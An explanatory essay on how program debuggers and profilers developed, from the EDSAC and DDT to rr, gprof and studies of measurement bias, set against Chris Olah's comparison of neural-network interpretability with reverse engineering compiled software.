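# How debuggers, profilers and decompilers matured, and whether tools for understanding neural networks will follow

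## What programs and neural networks are, and how the comparison between them is drawn

Debuggers, profilers and decompilers are tools for finding out what a computer program does. A debugger lets a programmer stop a program partway through a run and inspect its memory. A profiler measures where a program spends its time. A decompiler turns a finished program's machine instructions back into text that people can read. The first programmers, in the late 1940s, had almost no such tools, and their successors took about seventy years to build the ones that exist now.

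Neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots and image classifiers, pose a similar problem. A training procedure sets their internal numbers, and nobody writes down the resulting computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it. They often describe this work as reverse engineering, which means finding out how a program works from the finished product alone. Some expect their tools to mature as programmers' tools did, while others think the comparison is misleading.

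### From source code to a running program

Take a shop that adds a delivery charge of 5 to every order. A programmer could write:

```
price = read_number()
total = price + 5
print(total)
```

This text is source code, which is a program as people write it, with names and structure. A processor cannot run source code, so a compiler, itself a program, translates it into instructions for a particular kind of processor. The compiler's output, a file of instructions and data, is called the binary. On the processors in most desktop computers, the second line might become three bytes, which programmers write as 83 C0 05. The first two bytes mean "add the number that follows to eax", and the last byte is the 5. Eax is a register, a small storage slot inside the processor.

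The compiler uses the names "price" and "total" only to keep track of which value goes where, and it drops them from the compiled code unless the programmer asks for debug information, a set of records that link instructions back to source lines and names. The two variables also share one register, eax, which holds the price before the addition and the total after it.

A processor keeps the memory address of a binary's next instruction in a register. To run the binary, it repeatedly fetches the bytes at that address, carries out the instruction and advances the address to the next one. Some instructions set the register to a different address, which lets programs repeat steps or choose between them.

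The manufacturer's manual specifies what every instruction does, including in unusual cases. If eax holds 2,147,483,647, the largest number it can hold in the usual encoding for positive and negative whole numbers, adding 5 gives −2,147,483,644. This is the correct result under the processor's rules, though not in ordinary arithmetic. Such rules are called the semantics of the instructions.

A specification is a statement of what the program is supposed to do. Suppose the owner wants free delivery on orders above 50, but the three lines turn a price of 60 into 65. The program is wrong even though the processor followed its rules exactly, and nobody could discover the error from the binary alone.

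The program is also deterministic, so a price of 20 always gives 25. A programmer who sees a wrong total can therefore repeat the run and look more closely each time. Programs lose this property when they depend on the clock, random numbers or which of several processors reaches a piece of memory first.

### How a network comes about

The shop could train a neural network instead. Nobody would then write the rule. Someone would collect past orders, each a price with its correct total, and choose an architecture, the fixed pattern of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. The smallest possible one is a single neuron:

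output = w × price + b

The numbers w and b are the weights, which training has to find. Suppose they start at 0.5 and 0, and the first past order has a price of 4 and a total of 9. The output is 2, which is 7 too low. Training measures the error with a loss, here the squared difference, 49. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight: 2 × (−7) × 4 = −56 for w, and 2 × (−7) = −14 for b. Each weight then moves a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.01, w becomes 1.06 and b becomes 0.14, and the output for the same order rises from 2 to 4.38. After many passes through the orders, w settles near 1 and b near 5. This method is called gradient descent, and large networks are trained in essentially the same way, with billions of weights instead of two.

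In this case anyone can read the rule off the weights. It takes very little to spoil that. Put two neurons in between, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative (a common design), and training could just as well end here:

h₁ = max(0, 2 × price + 1)
h₂ = max(0, price − 3)
output = h₁ − h₂ + 1

For a price of 20, h₁ is 41, h₂ is 17 and the output is 25. The values 41 and 17 are activations, numbers that the network computes anew for each input, while the seven weights stay fixed. The network gives the right answer for every price from 3 upwards, although the delivery charge of 5 is not among its weights. For a price of 1 it outputs 4 instead of 6, and if the shop has never sold anything for less than 3, the mistake will not show up in any past order.

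Real networks are larger, and nobody writes their weights by hand. *Software 2.0*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, explains that typical networks have millions of weights, and that Karpathy had tried coding in weights and found it hard. A network can use hundreds of weights even for a task with a short written solution. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a network with 16 inputs and layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons. It has 422 weights, for a job that a processor does with one instruction, and its maker was surprised that so few were enough. For other tasks, no written solution existed. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, the researcher Chris Olah pointed out that people could train networks to classify images without knowing how to write a program to do it.

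### Olah's comparison of June 2022

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal essay by Olah from June 2022, gives the fullest statement of the comparison. Olah led the interpretability team at the AI company OpenAI before helping to found its competitor Anthropic. The first two columns below show how the essay pairs the parts of the two systems, and the third applies the pairs to the shop.

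| Computer programs | Neural networks | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | Recovering the rule "add 5" |
| Program binary | Network parameters (the weights) | The bytes 83 C0 05 and their neighbours; the seven weights |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture | The processor's cycle; the pattern of two neurons feeding an output |
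| Program state or memory | Layer representation or activations | 20 and then 25 in eax; the values 41 and 17 |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | "price" and "total"; whatever 41 and 17 stand for, if anything |

A virtual machine or interpreter is a program that runs other programs, as a processor does. A feature is a unit of meaning that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in a picture. The term "direction" covers features represented by a combination of neurons as well as by a single one.

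Olah's main argument is that a network's weights, like a program's code, are a finite description of what it does on every input, so someone who could understand the weights would not need to go through the inputs. An image classifier has far too many possible inputs for anyone to list its answers. If a picture has 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255, the number of possible pictures has more than 360,000 digits. Researchers call this explosion the curse of dimensionality, and programs are subject to it too. The shop program accepts some four billion different numbers, and most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try. People can still understand programs because the code is compact and determines the behaviour on all inputs. Olah grants that hundreds of billions of weights are a great many, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people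 often come to understand them.

Olah considers several ways around the problem that don't require reading the weights. Researchers can study toy networks with few inputs. They can examine only inputs close to a given one, as saliency maps do to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a decision. Or they can restrict themselves to realistic inputs, an approach Olah once favoured, but realistic pictures still vary in a huge number of ways, since any object might enter the frame from any side.

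The argument shows that a large input space does not rule out understanding, but people may still be unable to read the compact description. Seven weights cover every price the shop could charge, yet recovering "add 5" from them already takes some algebra, with separate cases for a neuron that is at zero and one that is not. Two such neurons allow at most four combinations of these cases, while fifty, given enough inputs, allow more than a quadrillion.

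Olah suggests looking for the network's equivalent of variables. A reader can't interpret a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y represent, which depends on how the rest of the program uses them. A reverse engineer has to work this out without variable names, after first deciding which stretches of memory count as one variable. In the shop's binary, a single register represents two variables. For a network, the corresponding task is to split the activations into parts that people can understand separately, which Olah calls arguably the central task of the field.

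Programs are easier to understand than they might be because hardware operates on whole bytes, so a byte usually holds one thing rather than eight unrelated bits. Olah suggests that functions applied neuron by neuron, like the cut-off at zero above, similarly encourage features to line up with single neurons. But many neurons still respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them.

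In the notes at the end of the essay, Olah concedes that a program written as one giant function might be hard to follow, but that one whose memory does not break down into variables with coherent meanings would be "terrifying" to understand. The comparison therefore supports optimism only if researchers can find the features, and gives a reason to expect failure if they cannot.

In the essay, Olah says the work will be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and does not promise that it will follow a recipe. In a talk the next year, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) guessed that any interesting network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but admitted to not knowing much about reverse engineering ordinary software.

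Source code has no counterpart in the table. In the same talk, Olah said that software engineers go from a design document to source code and then to a binary, while network builders go from a training objective straight to weights, with nothing like source code in between. A decompiler tries to recover something like a text that once existed, but an interpretability researcher has no such text to recover. Karpathy draws the comparison differently, treating the training data and the outline of the architecture as the source code and training as the compiler. On that reading the source is available, but it is of little help here, because the shop's list of past orders contains no explanation of why the network subtracts 3.

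### Earlier versions, and the name of the field

Olah had been trying out the comparison for years. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's terminology, reports that his 2015 blog post related neural networks to functional programming, a style of programming that combines functions. In November 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), wrote in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that Olah hoped for a kind of reverse compilation, which would turn a network into code that is faithful to the network and that people can understand, even if the code is as long as the Linux kernel. Olah replied that the post was pretty accurate.

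Wei Dai, a computer engineer, immediately asked in the comments how the result could be faithful when networks work with continuous quantities and code like the Linux kernel is discrete. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, answered that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because rounding in computer arithmetic makes even an exact copy of a network's outputs nearly impossible. He added that people do understand numerical algorithms, which answers the point about continuity. The team was aiming for a readable network that could replace the original with no loss of accuracy. This is a high standard that an outline of what the network roughly does would not meet.

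*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which opened the team's main series of articles, likened the team's work to the first looks at cells through a microscope. It described circuits, which are groups of features joined by weights, such as a car detector that responds to windows above wheels. In February 2021, *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) returned to the software comparison, likening weights to compiled instructions and neurons to registers that still need names. In place of a name, it used an automatically generated picture of what excites the neuron most. In the 80,000 Hours interview that year, Olah asked listeners to imagine that someone had found a binary on the internet in 2012 that could do what networks do, and said everybody would have rushed to reverse engineer it.

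*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues in December 2021, gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. It described the field as an attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, much as a programmer might turn a complicated binary into readable source code. Nelson Elhage, who had done some reverse engineering of software, wrote on the blog Made of Bugs that researchers can already trace a network's "execution" step by step and see every weight and activation, but they lack the algorithms and the names.

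The term "mechanistic interpretability" is a little older than its definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah coined it and first used it publicly in the series that began with *Zoom In*. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which many of his colleagues at Google's AI laboratory distrusted. One of them had told him that all interpretability was "bullshit". The term has since broadened, and Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses, ranging from research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network to any interpretability research. One of the four depends only on which research community the work comes from.

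*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in 2026 by the group that now continues the work at Anthropic, opens with the same ambition of reading a network as people read a computer program. It also shows that starting with the largest weights can mislead. The researchers rewrote a small language model as direct connections between its parts. The strongest direct connection from the text fragment "IN" favoured "utions" as the next fragment, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

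### The forecast as a set of premises

People often draw a prediction from the comparison. Olah's essay does not go that far, and the remark about operating systems is the nearest it comes. Set out in steps, the prediction runs:

1. Running and compiled programs were once opaque to the people who worked with them.
2. Tools came that let people see inside programs and explain what they do.
3. Trained neural networks are like compiled programs in the respects that made those tools possible.
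4. So tools that let people see inside networks and explain what they do will come.

The history of debuggers bears on premises 1 and 2 because it shows how little the first programmers could see and what had to change before they saw more. Profilers are a check on the word "explain" in premise 2, since a tool can give precise measurements and still mislead the person who reads them. Decompilers test the same premise more severely, by showing how much of the information destroyed in compilation anyone can recover. Cases in which people read hostile programs without source code, such as the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988, help separate what the tools contributed from what skilled readers did themselves.

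Premise 3, the likeness between networks and programs, needs a different kind of evidence. One experiment applied neuroscientists' methods for studying brains to a processor whose design is fully known, so the explanations could be checked. Another case is an electronic circuit produced by an automated search, which had no designer whose intentions could be recovered. Other evidence comes from small networks, where conditions are most favorable, and from large language models, which are the size that matters in practice.

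Published forecasts depend on inferring the conclusion from premises 1–3, and they usually add a date, which the premises don't imply. The software tools took decades to mature, so a person could accept all three premises and still doubt that tools for neural networks will arrive while the networks they explain are in use.

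## Debuggers, from the EDSAC to recorded execution

The EDSAC, one of the earliest computers to hold its program in memory, first ran at the University of Cambridge in May 1949. Its builders assumed that anyone who thought hard enough would get a program right, but their second program, which printed a table of prime numbers, failed. *The Discovery of Debugging* (Cox, 2008) quotes the machine's log entry for 7 May, "programme incorrect", and notes that a correct version did not run until two days later. *Paradigms Past* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1999) repeats a popular story that, contrary to the log, the first three programs all ran flawlessly.

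Maurice Wilkes, who led the project, then tried a harder program, which solved the Airy equation, used to help explain rainbows. According to the same article, its 126 lines contained 20 mistakes. Some were errors in punching the paper tape, such as a V for a U. Elsewhere Wilkes had left an instruction unfinished or put instructions in the wrong order. Campbell-Kelly (1990), in *The Airy Tape*, examined a surviving tape of the uncorrected program, which was probably the first non-trivial application written for a stored-program computer. One fault, a single-precision number where the program needed double precision, took 41 years to find. Wilkes later recalled walking between the EDSAC room and the punching equipment that June and realising that he would spend "a good part of the remainder of my life" looking for his own errors.

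In their 1951 textbook *The Preparation of Programs for an Electronic Digital Computer*, revised in 1957, Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill told newcomers that a program rarely works the first time. They recommended library routines that others had already tested. A check by a second competent programmer caught many errors, but it usually took too much time to be worthwhile.

### Post-mortems and Gill's checking routines

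Most early computers had a button that made the machine carry out one instruction, or "order", at a time, and many had screens that displayed the contents of memory. Wilkes and colleagues warned against hunting for errors this way because it was very slow, especially when the screen displayed numbers in binary, and it used up machine time that others were waiting for.

The EDSAC's programmers preferred to let the machine run and study a printed record afterwards. In the simplest method, called a post-mortem, the programmer waited until the machine stopped and, without clearing the memory, read in a small program that printed part of it. A more refined version read the original program tape a second time and printed only the orders and numbers that had changed. Programmers could also place break-point orders at strategic points in a program. These orders stopped the machine if the operator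 had pressed a key on the control desk.

A post-mortem gives only the final state. If a program overwrote a number early in the run, the printout showed the wrong number but not which order had put it there. Stanley Gill published methods for tackling this problem in 1951. He had begun research at Cambridge in the autumn of 1949, according to a catalogue of his papers at the Centre for Scientific Archives. Each of his checking routines sat in memory beside the program under test. It took one order at a time from the program, carried it out, printed a record of it and moved on to the next, so the processor never ran the program directly.

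The textbook demonstrates this on a program that computes π from the area under a curve. The first five orders of its main routine have the code letters A, U, T, A and F. A adds, U and T copy a result into memory, and F jumps to another part of the program. The printout, which programmers called a trace, therefore begins with AUTAF. Each jump starts a new line, and the next line, ATTSAUATAHNYTAG, comes from the subroutine that computes the area. A programmer looked for the first place where these letters differed from the program on paper.

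A quicker method was to plant jumps to a printing routine at a few chosen points. For the same program, this printed QADADADADADAD, followed by the digits of π. Q marks the start of the area subroutine, A the calculation of one height of the curve, and D a division. AD appears six times because the subroutine adds up six heights. If only five pairs had appeared, a programmer could have concluded that the loop had stopped one step early.

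Tracing every order slowed a program down a great deal, because the checking routine had to run several orders of its own for each one it examined. If the error came late in the run, most of the printing was wasted. Wilkes and colleagues described routines that reduced these problems by starting to trace only after the program had reached a certain point, or by keeping the last twenty jumps in memory and printing them once the machine had stopped. But they conceded in 1957 that checking routines were not used as universally as had once seemed likely, although they were hard to beat on short programs with intricate branching. They expected programmers to favour whatever was simplest to use, and thought it mattered how quickly an operator under pressure could find the right tape.

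None of this helped when a program carried out the intended operations but computed the wrong numbers. Programmers then needed an independent way to check the results. For a differential equation from astrophysics, the textbook suggests repeating some runs with a smaller step size and comparing one special case with a solution astronomers had already tabulated.

### Debugging at the machine

In the late 1950s, most users of large computers never touched them. At MIT they handed a deck of punched cards to the operators of an IBM 704 and came back for the results a few hours later or the next day. But on the university's TX-0, programmers could sign up for a period and have the whole machine to themselves. Jack Dennis, who joined the faculty around that time, described the change on a panel transcribed in DEC's *Jack Gilmore PDP-1 30th Anniversary 1990* (1990).

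The TX-0 came with an interactive debugger, UT-3, which accepted only numerical addresses in octal (base 8). A programmer could look at any location in memory, but had to remember what was there. Nelson Elhage's description of neural network research, in which every value is visible but the names are missing, also fits UT-3. Dennis and his colleague Thomas Stockham wrote a replacement called FLIT. It read the table of names that the assembler had produced while translating the program, so programmers could use their own names for locations. It also had breakpoints, places where a running program stops and hands control to the debugger. As far as Dennis could tell, no earlier interactive debugger had offered both.

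A group of MIT students, including Alan Kotok, then adapted FLIT for the PDP-1, DEC's first computer. They called the result DDT, for DEC Debugging Tape. The usual date is 1961, though the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry *Extend DDT* gives 1964.

*DEC Debugging Tape* (Kotok, 1964) explained how to use DDT. When a user typed "ldc 20/", DDT printed the contents of the location 20 places (in octal) after the label "ldc", for example "add 2653". The user could then type a replacement instruction and try the program again at once. In memory, "add 2653" was the octal number 402653, with nothing to mark it as an instruction. DDT could print the same contents as an instruction, a number or three characters, and the user had to know which made sense.

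DDT allowed one breakpoint at a time. When the user started the program, DDT saved the instruction at the chosen location and replaced it with one that returned control to DDT. When the program reached that location, DDT saved the registers and printed the address and the contents of the accumulator, the register used for arithmetic. The user could then inspect or change anything in the program and type P to proceed. DDT carried out the original instruction and let the program continue. If the breakpoint was in a loop, the user could type a number before the P, and DDT would stop again only after the program had passed the breakpoint that many times.

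Kotok listed places where this substitution would make a breakpoint go wrong. One was an instruction that the program modified as it ran, a common technique then. Another was an instruction that the program also used as data, since the program would read DDT's replacement instead. DDT also shared the PDP-1's memory with the program it was examining, so a bad enough error in that program could destroy the debugger. Dennis recalled that MIT later added hardware that protected DDT from anything a user's program did.

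### How a breakpoint works on a modern processor

Debuggers for today's desktop processors still replace instructions in this way. The shop program's second line, total = price + 5, became the bytes 83 C0 05, which add 5 to the register eax. To stop there when the price is 20, a debugger takes these steps:

1. It finds the address of the line's first instruction, saves the byte 83 and writes the byte CC over it. The memory now holds CC C0 05.
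2. The program runs at full speed until the processor reaches CC. That byte is a complete instruction, a trap, which makes the processor interrupt the program and pass control to the operating system.
3. The operating system suspends the program and notifies the debugger, which can now read eax and finds 20.
4. When the programmer asks to continue, the debugger writes 83 back. It also moves the address of the next instruction back by one byte, because the processor has already gone past the CC.
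5. The debugger has the processor run one instruction and stop again. Eax now holds 25.
6. The debugger writes CC back in case the program returns to this line, and lets the program go on.

The trap is one byte long because some instructions are only one byte. A longer trap could overwrite part of the next instruction, and another part of the program might jump to that instruction.

This lets the program run at almost full speed until it reaches the breakpoint, whereas Gill's routines slowed down every instruction. The programmer can also experiment. In step 3, they could change eax from 20 to 60 and see, without waiting for a new order, that the program still adds the delivery charge.

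### How the debugger knows names and lines

The steps above used the name "price" and the second line of the source code. The debugger gets both from the debug information, which compilers on Linux and many other systems write in a format called DWARF.

DWARF's line table links addresses to source lines. Other records give each variable's name, its type and where to find it, which can change from one instruction to the next. If the addition begins at address 1010, the information for the shop program amounts to this:

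| Address | What the processor is about to do | Source line | price | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | Add 5 to eax | 2 | In eax | No value yet |
| 1013 | Begin printing | 3 | No longer stored | In eax |

The debugger uses the type to display the contents of eax as a whole number, whereas DDT's users had to choose the format themselves. If the programmer stops the program at line 3 and asks for the price, the debugger can only report that it is unavailable, because the addition has overwritten it.

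Sharing one register between two variables is an optimisation, a change that makes a program faster or smaller without altering its results. Optimisation can also make a debugger display a wrong value. Suppose a program sets a variable called "status" to 1 on line 4 and first uses it on line 9. The compiler may move the assignment to just before line 9. A programmer who stops at line 6 and inspects "status" may then see an older value, though the source code says it should be 1. In *Symbolic Debugging of Optimized Code* (1982), John Hennessy called such variables noncurrent and showed how a debugger could detect them and, in some cases, recover the value the programmer expected.

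The debugger can do this only if the compiler records its changes accurately, and compilers make mistakes in these records. In *Debug Information Validation for Optimized Code* (2020), Li, Ding and colleagues tested GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers, and found dozens of bugs in the compilers' debug information. Programs can run correctly despite such bugs, so ordinary tests do not catch them. Programmers often avoid the problem by turning off most optimisations while they debug, but then the program they examine is not quite the one their users run.

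### Recording a run

A breakpoint helps only if the failure happens again. Some programs behave differently from run to run, for instance because they use several threads (sequences of instructions that take turns or run at the same time), and may fail only once in a thousand runs. Stopping such a program at a breakpoint can also change the timing enough to make the failure disappear.

Record-and-replay tools make a program's run repeatable. One of them, rr, came out of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) explains how it works. A program gets anything from outside, such as the time or the contents of a file, through system calls, which are requests to the operating system. While recording, rr intercepts the calls whose results could vary, stores those results, and records the order in which threads and processes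 run. During replay, it returns the stored results instead of asking the operating system, and follows the recorded order. The rest of the run is deterministic, so it repeats without being recorded.

Signals, messages that the operating system can send to a program at any moment, need extra care because the replay has to deliver each one at exactly the point where it arrived during recording. An instruction's address isn't enough to identify that point, because a loop may pass the same address a million times. The tool must also record how far the run had got, which requires support from the processor and operating system. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2016) reported in *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* that recording works on ordinary machines, but only if the processor and operating system meet some non-obvious constraints.

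Earlier recorders captured an entire virtual machine, altered the core of the operating system, added instructions throughout the program or required a special compiler. rr, described in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), did none of these and still had low overhead on programs that did little in parallel. Highly parallel programs slow down far more, because rr runs only one thread at a time. A program that keeps four processors busy will take about four times as long on one, even without the overhead of recording. The logs are also large. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* proposes a lighter method for Servo, an experimental browser engine. It records only the messages between threads and the order in which the threads run, so it removes only some of the variation between runs.

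With a recording, programmers can also work backwards. If a number in memory is wrong, they can ask the debugger for the last instruction that changed it. The debugger returns to an earlier point in the recording and replays it forwards, watching that location. This supplies the history that a post-mortem lacks, and programmers can go over the same failed run as often as they like. (Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, even with their random choices switched off.)

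### Can a tool find the fault by itself?

A debugger leaves the programmer to decide where to look. Scowen (1972), in *Debugging Computer Programs*, a survey for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, saw this as the basic handicap of tools that programmers have to direct, because using them well requires some idea of where the error is. Researchers have since built tools that point to the likely place. Tarantula, a well-known example, runs a set of tests and gives each line of the program a score:

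score = F / (F + P)

F is the share of failing tests that run the line, and P is the share of passing tests that do. If two of two failing tests and one of eight passing tests run a line, it scores 1 / (1 + 0.125), or about 0.89. A line that every test runs scores 0.5. The programmer then reads the lines from the highest score to the lowest.

For years, researchers judged such tools by how far down the list the faulty line appeared. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Chris Parnin and Alessandro Orso tested one of them, Tarantula, with programmers. They asked 34 graduate students to find and fix a fault in each of two programs, a version of Tetris and NanoXML, a library that reads structured text files. The students had Tarantula's ranked list for one task and only the usual debugging tools for the other.

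Overall, the list made no significant difference to how quickly participants finished. The most skilled fixed the Tetris fault faster with it, but they gained nothing measurable on NanoXML, the harder task. For some participants, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty line up or down the list, from 7th to 35th for Tetris and from 83rd to 16th for NanoXML. This had no significant effect either. Participants jumped around the list, following their own hunches, rather than working down from the top, and many who looked at the faulty line did not recognise the fault and kept searching.

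The experiment shows that a better score on the researchers' measure need not save a programmer any time, though two faults and 34 students are too few to show that ranking never helps. The researchers assumed that people would recognize the fault when they saw it, but people also had to understand why the line was wrong, which often depended on code elsewhere.

### What debuggers depended on

Debuggers depended on machine features such as trap instructions and protected memory, and on someone who knew what the program was for. Scowen gives the example of a programmer who types 997 instead of 977. The program is legal but does the wrong job, and no compiler can be expected to detect the mistake. Tarantula also depends on this knowledge, because someone must first decide which tests have failed.

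Above all, debuggers depended on compilers. Scowen argued in 1972 that a compiler could easily store tables for interpreting memory after a failure, and thought a compiler was poor if it forced people to learn machine language to debug their programs, as many compilers did. In *A Survey of Current Debugging Concepts*, a report for NASA, Kocher (1969) had found few if any computer systems with a comprehensive set of symbolic debugging tools, eight years after DDT. Programmers on the spacecraft project Kocher studied worried that such tools would take up too much memory and running time.

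Britain's KDF9 computer shows why they worried. It had two compilers for the language Algol, one for testing programs and one for running them once they were correct. Scowen reports that the first compiler produced such slow programs that people had to use the second to debug some of them.

Compilers could supply names and line numbers because these were already in the programmer's source code. Without the compiler's records, a debugger displayed only instructions and numbers, and the reader had to work out what the program did. Dennis had to do this with the TX-0's first assembler, which arrived as a binary tape with no listing. Some of its instructions relied on subtle tricks. For example, after a successful comparison the machine's accumulator always held the number 1, and a later instruction could use that 1 for an unrelated purpose.

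## Profilers, and how they were found to mislead

A program can give correct answers and still take too long. Debuggers are of limited help with this, because a slow run has no single moment when something goes wrong. A profiler adds up the time spent in each part of the program over the whole run. It usually lists the program's routines (named pieces of code that other parts of the program can call), starting with the one that took the most time.

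It is hard to tell from source code how fast a program will run. If the shop's program compares each of 1,000 orders with each of 500 customers, the line that makes the comparison runs 500,000 times, but it looks like any other line. In *An empirical study of FORTRAN programs* (1971), the computer scientist Donald Knuth examined programs that a wide variety of people had written in FORTRAN, a language for scientific calculation. He called a table of how often each statement runs a "profile", and urged programmers to make such tables routinely.

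People sometimes cite this study for a "90/10 rule", that 90% of a program's time is spent in 10% of its code. In a 2004 message to a discussion group on compilers, *Re: 90/10 rule... source?*, Derek Jones called the rule a possible urban legend. The figure is 90% in one of Knuth's examples, but around 50% in many others. In *Unrolling Loops in FORTRAN* (1979), Dongarra and Hinds put the critical part at 3% of the source code, often a few short loops.

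Programmers were bad at guessing which part that was. In a 1974 passage reproduced on the blog of the software company MathWorks, Knuth wrote that people who used measurement tools universally found that "their intuitive guesses fail". He was reporting experience and did not test this in an experiment. He wanted every compiler to report automatically which parts of a program took the most time to run.

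### Counting and sampling

The first profilers counted executions. A patent by Ingalls (1972), *Execution Time Analyzer*, describes a tool that copied a FORTRAN program and added counters to the copy. The programmer ran the copy, and the tool then printed the source code with the number of executions beside each statement. The counts were exact, but the tool could only estimate the time, since some statements take far longer than others.

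A sampling profiler instead uses a clock to interrupt the program at regular intervals, and records which instruction the processor has reached. If a quarter of the samples fall in one routine, that routine probably takes about a quarter of the running time. Sampling more often gives a more detailed profile, but each interruption slows the program down.

Susan Graham, Peter Kessler and Marshall McKusick combined the two methods at Berkeley in 1982. Their paper, *gprof*, describes the profiler they built to help speed up part of a compiler. When a program is compiled for profiling, the compiler adds a few instructions to the start of each routine, which record where the call came from and add one to a counter. While the program runs, the operating system samples it 60 times a second. A 10-second run gives 600 samples, so a routine that takes a quarter of the time will collect 150, give or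 take ten or so.

Graham and colleagues wanted to know more than each routine's own time. In a large program, many parts may share one routine for sorting, and a programmer needs to know which of them is responsible for the cost. Neither the counts nor the samples contain this information, so gprof estimates it:

time charged to a caller = routine's total time × (calls from that caller ÷ all calls)

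The total includes the time of any further routines that the routine calls. The formula is correct only if every call to a routine takes the same time. Suppose a sorting routine takes 10 seconds in all. Part A of a program calls it 90 times with short lists, and part B calls it 10 times with long ones:

| Caller | Calls | True time per call | True total | Time gprof charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
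| A | 90 | 0.01 s | 0.9 s | 9 s |
| B | 10 | 0.91 s | 9.1 s | 1 s |

A programmer who relies on the last column will work on A. Removing all 90 calls would save only 0.9 seconds instead of the expected 9. The column would still show 9 and 1 seconds if A's calls were the slow ones, because the formula uses only the number of calls and the total time.

Graham and colleagues stated this assumption and warned that it could hide calls that were faster or slower than average. Later profilers avoid the assumption by recording the whole chain of callers with each sample. The paper also suggests a use for gprof that doesn't depend on it. Someone who has to change the output format of an unfamiliar program can look up the operating system's "write" call in the profile, see which routines call it, and work back to the one that needs changing.

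### Profiling whole systems at Digital

By its makers' account, gprof slowed programs by 5% to 30%. It covered one program at a time, and the programmer had to compile that program specially. *Continuous Profiling* (Anderson, Berc and colleagues, 1997) described a profiler from Digital Equipment Corporation that could run all the time on machines in ordinary use. The paper reported that the profiler took more than 5,200 samples a second on each processor and slowed most workloads by 1% to 3%. It covered everything on the machine, including the operating system, and worked on unmodified binaries.

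This was possible because Digital's processors contained counters that could interrupt the machine after a chosen number of events, such as clock cycles. Earlier profilers often used a timer that other parts of the system also used. If a program does some task at every tick of that timer, the samples will catch the task too often or miss it altogether. Digital's profiler randomly varied the interval between samples to prevent this.

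With so many samples, the researchers could measure the delay at a single instruction. In a loop that copied numbers from one part of memory to another, 13 instructions took 140 clock cycles on average, although they could have taken 8. One instruction, which stored a number, accounted for 114.5 of the cycles. The profiler's analysis tool listed three possible reasons for this delay, all to do with the memory system, but a person had to judge whether they were right. The researchers thought one of the three was probably not a real problem.

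Engineers used the profiler to find a fault in a commercial database, and fixing it cut one query's running time from 180 hours to 14. The researchers also found that the running time of a standard test program, wave5, varied by as much as 11% between runs. They traced most of the variation to one routine and suspected that the operating system was placing the program's data differently in memory each time.

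### Link order and the size of the environment

In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) showed how much such placement could matter. They asked a routine question, whether the extra optimisations at level O3 of the compiler GCC make programs faster than those at level O2. They measured the speedup as the running time with O2 divided by that with O3, so a result above 1 favours O3. They ran each of 12 standard test programs 5,940 times.

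They then varied two details that should not matter. One was link order, the order in which a program's separately compiled files go into the final binary. They tried 33 orders for the program perlbench, and the speedup from O3 ranged from 0.92 to 1.10. A researcher could have concluded that O3 made the program slower or faster, depending on the order. Repeated runs with the same order gave nearly the same result, so more repetition would not have exposed the problem.

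The other detail was the environment, a block of text settings that the operating system passes to each program. For a program called lbm, lengthening a setting it never used changed the speedup from 0.88 to 1.09. The effects also appeared on an older processor and with Intel's own compiler, and the best link order for one processor was not the best for another.

To explain the effect of the environment, the researchers proposed that a longer environment shifts the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps its temporary values, and that the processor handles some stack positions faster than others. They tested this by forcing the stack to start at the same address every time and varying the environment again. The effect disappeared in every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment into another area of memory and so shifts its other data. When they fixed the position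 of that area too, most of the remaining effect disappeared.

The researchers could not determine why link order affected a program's speed on a real processor. In a simulated processor, whose workings they could inspect, one program's speed depended on whether a short loop fitted into a single block of the processor's fast memory. Intel's processor had a feature that might behave similarly, but Intel did not publish its full details, and the researchers could neither measure it directly nor switch it off. A processor's manual defines what every instruction computes, but the time an instruction takes can depend on hardware details that the manufacturer keeps secret.

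Mytkowicz and colleagues also surveyed 133 papers from four leading conferences. None of the 88 with a section on experiments dealt adequately with this kind of bias, and their median reported speedup was 10%, small enough that chance differences in memory placement could produce it. They proposed measuring in many randomly varied set-ups and comparing the averages, which removes only the bias from factors that someone has thought to vary. Across 484 combinations of link order and environment size, O3 made perlbench 0.7% faster, with a margin of 0.3 percentage points.

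### Four Java profilers

The 2009 experiments timed whole programs. The next year, the same researchers tested profilers. *Evaluating the accuracy of Java profilers* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2010) compared four common ones (xprof, hprof, jprofile and yourkit) on Java programs. The profilers often disagreed about which methods (Java's term for routines) were "hot", meaning they took the most time, and in each such case at least one profiler had to be wrong.

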